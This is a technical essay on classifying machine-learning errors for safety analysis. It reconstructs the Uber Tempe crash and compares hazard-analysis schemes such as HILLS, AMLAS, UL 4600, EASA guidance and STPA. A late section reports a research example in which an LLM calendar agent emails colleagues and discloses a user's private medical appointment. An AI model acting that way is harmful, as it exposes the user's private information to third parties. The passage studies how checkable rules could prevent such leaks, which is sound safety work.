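| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
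| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | No change |
| 0 | 39 mph | – | – |

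The car was in the right lane, so the software predicted no conflict with an object travelling along the left lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer to the right of the object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked and the software detected an emergency, but it suppressed braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, which may not have begun by the time the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. Most of the car's earlier loss of speed was for a planned right turn, not a response to Herzberg.

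### Rules that turned labels into a hazard

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted paths. It gave each labelled object a goal, such as following its lane, and combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Three rules weakened these predictions:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
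- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing the road. The software could still project a path from the person's speed and direction, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

A fourth rule governed emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (an extra 5 m/s² of deceleration each second). The software first held back its braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If it could still avoid the collision within both limits, it then braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking fully to soften the crash.

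Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

### Which outputs were wrong?

In this table, an output is harmless alone if better rules in the rest of the system could have prevented the crash despite it.

| Output | Was it wrong? | Harmless alone? | Rule that made it matter |
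|---|---|---|---|
| The object's position | Apparently not | Yes | The software dropped earlier positions at each new label. |
| "Vehicle" | Yes | Yes | A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane. |
| "Other" | It was uninformative rather than false. | Yes | "Other" objects counted as stationary. |
| "Bicycle" | Yes, by most labelling guides | Yes | A bicycle's goal was also to follow its lane. |
| "Stationary" or "along the left lane" | Yes | No, unless something else checked the path | The planner relied on the predicted path. |
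| Plan to steer right | Yes, because Herzberg was walking that way | No, unless something else overrode it | The planner treated her as stationary. |
| "Fully in the car's path" | No | Yes | The software suppressed braking. |

The first and last rows contain correct outputs that the system failed to use. The sensors had been locating Herzberg for more than five seconds, and a line through those positions would have led into the car's lane. The NTSB did not publish measured position errors, so the positions can only be called "apparently" correct. The prediction at 1.2 seconds before impact correctly put her in the car's path, even though the label was still "bicycle", but the emergency rule then delayed the response.

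"Bicycle" is the least serious wrong label, because a bicycle was there. Even if the software had labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road. But it might have predicted her path correctly if that label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use her movement.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) attributes the accident to a perception system that could not classify the pedestrian consistently. It argues for formal requirements that engineers can test automatically, including some that go beyond standard detection scores. A requirement for stable labels would have exposed the switching between classes, but a stable label did not ensure a correct path prediction. The label remained "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for most of that time the software still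 expected the pedestrian to follow the left lane.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

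Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Without help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the stated upper limit for the system's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The test car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

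### The operator

The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that night, and the operator spent 34 per cent of that time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. The operator looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

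Phone records show that the operator's personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The operator told investigators that the distraction was the tablet used to log events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. Defence lawyers later said the operator was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on the personal phone, on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The video shows that the operator wasn't looking at the road, but the accounts differ on what the operator was looking at.

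About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had logged events on a laptop but also helped watch the road, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it knew that some were not watching the road.

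### Braking from 1.2 seconds

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency, travelling at 19.3 m/s. To stop in that distance it needed

*a* = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s².

Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so a stop was just within its physical limits if the brakes acted instantly. It was beyond the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to

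*v* = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8.0 m/s, or about 18 mph.

This assumes full braking at once, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s³. If braking builds up from zero at that rate, after *t* seconds the car has covered 19.3*t* − 5*t*³/6 metres and its speed is 19.3 − 5*t*²/2 m/s. It reaches Herzberg after 1.22 seconds at about 15.6 m/s (35 mph), before braking has reached 7 m/s².

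| Response | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s² | 18 mph |
| Braking that builds up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later | 24 mph |
| Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| One-second delay, then immediate braking at 7 m/s² | 37 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

All but the last row are estimates that ignore delays in the software and brakes. The 35 mph figure also ignores that the car was already slowing gently for the turn. If the extra braking had added to that slowing, the impact speed would have been nearer 30 mph. The difference between the first and third rows is large for the person struck, because a car at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy it has at 39 mph, while at 35 mph it has about four fifths. Immediate braking would also have given Herzberg about 0.4 seconds more to get out of the way.

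Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. The software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it would have sounded the alert and slowed gradually. Allowing it to brake hard after the delay would have reduced the impact speed by only about 2 mph. To gain much, Uber had to change both parts of the emergency rule and raise the limit on how fast braking built up.

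In the Cruise crash, removing any one of three contributions would probably have kept the car still. At Tempe, the restrictions on braking overlapped, so an analyst who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none was important.

### Keeping the tracking history

The best chance to avoid the crash came earlier, about 2.2 seconds before impact. By the same arithmetic, the car could have stopped within Uber's two limits if it had started braking then. Until that point the situation would not have counted as an emergency, so the one-second delay would not have applied. At that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the left lane.

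*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash to show why this kind of error is hard to trace. A wrong predicted path can come from a flaw in the predictor or from wrong labels it receives. The paper proposes asking what would have happened if perception had labelled the pedestrian correctly, or if the predictor had always been right. It also proposes automating such questions, because a driving record contains so much data.

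If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, even with the same labels, it would have had about three seconds of steady movement across the road by 2.5 seconds before impact. That is strong evidence of someone crossing, but the goal of following the lane might still have outweighed it. While the label stayed "bicycle" for 1.1 seconds, she must have walked more than a metre toward the car's lane. The software had those positions and still predicted a path along the left lane. Keeping the history would have improved the odds of predicting that she would cross, but the software also needed to include crossing among a bicycle's possible goals.

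In a simulation, Uber ran the data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking early enough to avoid her. It kept tracking histories and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but it also included other changes, so the result cannot be attributed to those two alone. Because the new version labelled her correctly so early, the simulation does not show how it would have performed with the original sequence of wrong labels.

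### An attentive operator

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first because the car was still coming out of a bend. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was in plain view. The NTSB calculated that the driver could then have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds.

This looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time, about two seconds, from the time to impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. At 44 mph the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so the operator had roughly 2.7 seconds to react, less the time the brakes took to respond. This correction strengthens the conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash.

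Relying on the operator was not necessarily a sound design. The operator had to notice that the car was not responding and act within about three seconds, after hours of trips on which it usually did respond. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse at it as failures become rarer.

### The board's findings and what changed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of distraction by a personal phone. It listed several contributing factors:

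- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

None of the software's rules appears in that statement. The NTSB addresses them in its separate findings, where it concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its system, and that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, calls the board's conclusions surprising because the board accepted the evidence that people monitor automation badly. The choice of headline cause matters because replacing a distracted operator would have left every rule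 in place. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of its actions and decisions.

The courts dealt only with the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024), which uses the crash to model who was responsible for what, reports that the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability.

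Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and would brake to reduce the impact of a crash it could not avoid. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car, added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

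Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased needless hard braking. That is encouraging, but driving a short loop at 25 mph is a weak test of a rule Uber had introduced for speeds of up to 45 mph.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists this recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. Those recommendations were still open in July 2026, according to BTW Media (2026).

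### Starting from the hazard

*Models and methods for collision analysis* applied eight accident-analysis methods to the crash to find one suitable for a planned British road investigation branch. It recommended AcciMap, which charts how decisions at every level, from regulators down to the people and equipment involved, contributed to an accident. AcciMap suits an investigation after the event, but some safety engineers were more interested in what Uber could have found beforehand.

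Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, argued that a proper hazard identification would have caught both the unsuitable object categories and the loss of movement data at each relabelling. His November 2019 email, which commented on press reports of the findings, is reproduced in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019). Ladkin had the benefit of hindsight, but Uber's own practice supports his point about the categories. Uber had identified people crossing away from crosswalks as a hazard for its operators, but left this hazard out of its software's goals. Its training course put operators on a closed track with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for such people, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

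The relabelling problem was less obvious. Each label change had a limited effect, and the rule about history would have looked reasonable for an object that changed label once. Finding the danger required asking how the car could fail to brake for a person crossing, as analysts do in an STPA, and then working back to the effect of repeated label changes.

Ladkin was more forgiving about the braking. Leaving two emergency systems on means analysing every way they could interact, which can be an enormous task, and frequent needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. These are fair reasons for each decision on its own. But Uber turned off Volvo's braking, limited its own and halved the number of people watching the road, and the NTSB found that the company had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager to consider the combined effect.

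Driscoll questioned why the car needed detailed labels, and suggested that it might be enough for avoiding collisions to separate objects that are dangerous to hit from harmless ones such as plastic bags. Ug Free (2019) replied in the same discussion that software needs labels to predict how an object will move next. That is true of a child standing at the kerb, whose position so far gives no warning of a sudden step into the road. But Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road for more than five seconds, and her movement alone was enough to predict her path.

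## The schemes compared on the same cases

An analyst using the NASA Ames modes would classify the incorrect labels in the Tempe crash as hazardous outputs. Under ISO 21448, the same labels are effects of an insufficiency, and in an STPA they are possible reasons the car did not brake. Engineers in the process industry, in aviation and at several standards bodies have other schemes. The cases a scheme can classify depend mostly on what it sorts and what it compares an output with.

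### Guide words for learned components

HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides a plant into functions, called nodes, and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of" with attributes of each node. For "no" and "flow", for example, the team asks what could stop the flow, what would happen as a result and how to prevent it.

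In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP to ML components and called the result HILLS. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The analysis has three levels.

| Level | Some of the nodes | Example of a deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No data arrives from the camera. | Erratic trajectory |
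| ML life cycle | Data collection, labelling, deployment | Someone gives an image the wrong label. | Low prediction accuracy |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection | Badly chosen settings spoil the extracted features. | Wrong outputs |

Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards" because they can do no damage until they affect the system level. They redefine "less" and "more" to mean amounts of data instead of amounts of water, and add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for attacks) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

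HAZOP assumes that a problem arises only when something deviates from the design intent. A detector that correctly reads a stop sign for the exit lane is working as intended, so a team examining only the detector would miss the hazard. A team examining the whole system could find it, because the car deviates from the design intent when it brakes for that sign.

Connecting the levels is the weakest part of HILLS. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that "no action" at the system level prompts a check of "no localisation" lower down. But they acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that matching works only if people choose the same ones. Their alternative is a network of conditional probabilities, which so far contains only illustrative numbers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021)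 uses a more conventional method, feeding HAZOP results into a fault tree whose basic events include different types of misclassification. Engineers can then work out how often each type can be allowed to occur.

### AMLAS, TR 5469 and UL 4600

AMLAS, guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, starts from safety requirements that engineers have already assigned to the ML component. Developers turn these into requirements for performance and robustness, and an output is wrong if it breaks one of them. When they install the model, they log its erroneous behaviour and argue that the rest of the system can tolerate it. AMLAS therefore covers harmless errors, but it leaves correct outputs with hazardous results to the earlier system-level analysis.

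ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI technologies and their uses. Engineers can assess Class I AI with existing safety standards. Class II AI needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Separate "usage levels" describe how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. A pedestrian detector stays in the same class whether or not it detects the pedestrian, so the report provides no way to classify a single output. ISO and IEC have since worked on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440.

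UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and revised in 2022 and 2023. It requires a safety case, and developers test the claims in that case against measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppose one claim is that the detector never loses a pedestrian for more than half a second. A longer gap is evidence against that claim, even if it put nobody in danger and nobody noticed it. A correct output with a hazardous result can also be evidence against a claim, but only if the safety case includes a claim that it contradicts.

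### Aviation

Aviation safety assessments often need probabilities as well as categories. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tells each applicant to "establish a taxonomy of AI/ML constituent failures" rather than giving a fixed list of errors. A constituent is one or more models together with the processing around them. The applicant then estimates how likely each failure mode is and how later processing changes that probability. In Pai's taxiing example, combining 12 images makes a failed warning much rarer than a miss in one image, provided the misses are independent. EASA also wants applicants who rely on duplicate components to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

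To estimate the error in operation, an applicant can start from the error on the available data and add an allowance for new inputs:

*E*_out ≤ *E*_in + generalisation gap.

EASA points out that these are averages. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of a detector's images come from night flights, and that it fails on 40 per cent of those and on none of the others. Its average error rate is 2 per cent, which doesn't show how often it fails at night. EASA therefore also suggests that applicants look for parts of the operational design domain (ODD) where errors are concentrated.

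EASA does provide fixed classes for uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training data leave out part of the ODD, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, including sensor noise and noisy labels.

Some engineers dispute that a model can have failure modes. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told a safety mailing list that opinion had split as it once had over ordinary software, and that EASA's acceptance of failure rates for models seemed to contradict its position on software. Opponents of failure rates usually argue that a fixed program always gives the same answer to the same input, so nothing about it is random. Supporters usually reply that the inputs vary, and an engineer can measure how often the program is wrong over a given mix of them. That measurement is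 enough for a safety assessment, but the rate depends on the inputs as well as the model, so it may change when the aircraft flies somewhere new.

The word "correct" causes a related confusion. SAE International and EUROCAE drafted the aviation standard ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe) for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. Their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. By that usage, a detector allowed to miss one image in ten can be correct even when it misses a sign.

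The draft also leaves out human factors and the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. SAE and EUROCAE had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

EASA's rules are unfinished too. EASA describes its first proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

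The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network does the job of a slower conventional algorithm, so the algorithm's answer is an obvious reference value, but few perception tasks have such a convenient one. An FAA report by Paul, Prince and colleagues covers a harder example, a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, and uses safety assessments at several levels to look for failure conditions inherent to AI.

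### What each scheme sorts

| Scheme | What it sorts | What makes something "wrong" | Harmless errors | Correct but hazardous outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard contribution modes | Outputs | Distance from a reference value | No mode | Two modes |
| ISO 21448 | Causes, and the effects that follow | A contribution to hazardous behaviour | "Potential" insufficiencies at most | Specification gaps |
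| HILLS | Deviations | Departure from the design intent | Some, as latent hazards | Only at the system level |
| STPA | Control actions | A command that can lead to a hazard | No class | Included |
| AMLAS | Breaches of requirements | An ML safety requirement | Included in a log | Left to earlier analysis |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technologies and uses | Not defined for outputs | No class | No class |
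| UL 4600 | Claims and evidence | A contradicted claim | Included if an indicator measures them | Included if a claim covers them |
| EASA concept paper | Failure modes chosen by the applicant | A performance requirement | Included | No class among the failure modes |

AMLAS and the EASA paper assess a component against its own requirements, so they include harmless errors but miss correct outputs that have hazardous results. STPA does the opposite. The hazard contribution modes were meant to cover correct outputs with hazardous results, and they do, but they leave out every error that is not hazardous.

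### Six cases

The next table applies five of the schemes to cases from earlier sections. It leaves out AMLAS and UL 4600 because their results depend on which requirements or claims the developers wrote, and TR 5469 because it has no classes for outputs. "None" means that no class fits the case, and "two" means that more than one does.

| Case | Contribution modes | ISO 21448 | HILLS | STPA | EASA concept paper |
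|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector keeps missing a pedestrian, and the car does not brake. | Two: Expected or Unexpected with Error | Output insufficiency | "No" detection | Missing braking command | Failure mode |
| A tracker bridges a one-frame miss. | None | None, unless it is dangerous in combination | Latent hazard | None | Failure mode, offset by later processing |
| A car brakes hard for a correctly read sign in another lane. | Two: Expected or Unexpected and Accurate | Insufficiency of specification | None for the detector | Unsafe braking command | None for the detector |
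| Annotators dispute the label "rider", and the car relies on it and does not brake. | Two: Accurate or with Error | Two: either kind of insufficiency | Two: "wrong" or "incapable" label | Missing braking command | Aleatory uncertainty |
| At Tempe, the label keeps changing. | With Error for each wrong label, none for the discarded history | Two: both kinds of insufficiency | None that fits well | Missing braking command | Failure mode, if the applicant listed it |
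| A user rejects correct advice. | None | None, unless it counts as misuse | "No" action by the user | Missing command from the user | None in the safety assessment |

Several entries are debatable. For instance, the two modes in the first row reduce to one if the validation report shows how often the detector missed people in similar conditions.

The disputed label is hard to classify under almost every scheme. Even EASA's single entry is doubtful, because if more careful labelling would settle the dispute, the uncertainty is a lack of knowledge and so arguably epistemic. *The ML FMEA in Action*, a recent version of FMEA for machine learning, addresses the problem by adding a step for constructing the ground truth or reward signal, so analysts can examine the reference value before they judge any output by it.

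In the Tempe case, the contribution modes can describe the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" one at a time, but they have no class for the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions, because that rule was not an ML output. A team using HILLS could easily note a wrong label, but none of the new guide words would lead the team to consider a label that changes too often. The ordinary guide word "more" might have done so, but HILLS redefines it as an amount of data.

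The case where the user rejects correct advice fits best into schemes that treat people as part of the system. Qi and colleagues treat the user as a node, and STPA treats the user as a controller who fails to give a necessary command. EASA covers human factors in a separate part of its concept paper.

STPA has an entry for every case except the bridged miss. This helps in a search for hazards, but three of the six cases share the same entry, "missing braking command". The analyst has to continue to the causal scenarios to find out whether to retrain a detector, revise a labelling guide or rewrite a tracking rule. ISO 21448 distinguishes these repairs better, but it leads to more arguments about which kind of insufficiency is present.

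### An email with no single right answer

All six cases have a reference value, even if people disagree about it. A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, and its actions may have no reference value. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent suggests moving the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

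Many other times and wordings would have been acceptable, and cancelling the meeting might have been too. The contribution modes therefore lack a definite reference for accuracy. The email is accurate when compared with the calendar, because the user does have the appointment, but it is an error if the reference is a requirement to protect private information. ISO 21448 does not apply because it covers only road vehicles. STPA needs no reference value, because the analyst asks only whether sending this email in this situation could lead to a loss.

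Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. They developed it on a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin-dosing algorithm and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA already allows for losses other than injury, but PHASE makes the analyst look for them, including lost privacy. It also distinguishes three common types of unsafe control action:

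- a controller malfunctions
- developers make a poor design decision, or someone misuses the system
- people or teams fail to communicate or coordinate

If the agent had instructions to leave out private details and ignored them, the email belongs to the first type. If the developers let the agent write emails with access to the whole calendar and no rule about privacy, the email belongs to the second. Both may be true, so PHASE can also give one tool call two classes, though each calls for a different fix. None of Rismani and colleagues' own cases involves an agent.

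PHASE also lets a component change roles. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning in effect controls them. A doctor who rejects a correct warning then breaks a rule as well as making a mistake, and an analyst would have to ask whether the rule helps when the warning is wrong.

Doshi and colleagues use STPA to replace the missing reference value with rules. They list the people affected, what each of them values and how the agent could damage it. From this they derive two requirements, that emails must not disclose private information and that everyone attending a meeting must promptly hear of a change. They then rewrite both as conditions that software can check before a tool call runs. The first amounts to

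*D*(*y*) ∩ *N*(*r*) = ∅,

where *D*(*y*) is the set of calendar details that email *y* draws on, and *N*(*r*) is the set of details that recipient *r* may not see. The email about the appointment fails, while any email about the new time that leaves the appointment out passes, whatever its wording. The second condition is that an email to each attendee must directly follow every change.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the agent's tools. Without the rules, the analysis program quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data. With them, it found no violations among the sequences it explored, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The guarantee depends on someone correctly marking the appointment as private, and they had yet to build software that enforces the rules on a working agent.

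The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of blocking all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent probably has to list the events to find the clash, so this would block the notification that the second rule requires. A call can also satisfy both rules, and so count as correct, but still be hazardous, for example by moving a meeting that was too important to move.

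### Do analysts agree, and do they find more hazards?

The evidence for these schemes is thin. Qi and colleagues demonstrated HILLS on one vehicle and did not compare its results with those of an ordinary HAZOP. Smith and colleagues supported the contribution modes with four examples of their own. For PHASE, the lead author carried out all three case studies, and the other authors and outside experts checked parts of the work. Rismani and colleagues also tried the PHASE guideline with students in a graduate course. They used the trial to improve the guideline but did not measure whether the students reached the same answers.

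A qualitative comparison on image generators found STPA more structured than FMEA and better at revealing hazards that come from how a company organises its development. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA did better in every comparison, but they promote the method.

Rismani and colleagues accept that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and recommend that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. Such a comparison would need some care. The usual measure is kappa, which also appeared in the study of dermatologists:

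*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of cases on which two analysts agree and *p*_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 70 of 100 outputs. If both use four classes equally often, *p*_e is 0.25 and *κ* is 0.6, which is respectable. If both put 85 per cent of outputs into "harmless" and 5 per cent into each of the other three, *p*_e is 0.73 and *κ* is about −0.1, slightly worse than chance. Most perception errors are harmless, so the second situation is the more realistic one, and a study that reported only the 70 per cent would make a scheme look much more dependable than it is.
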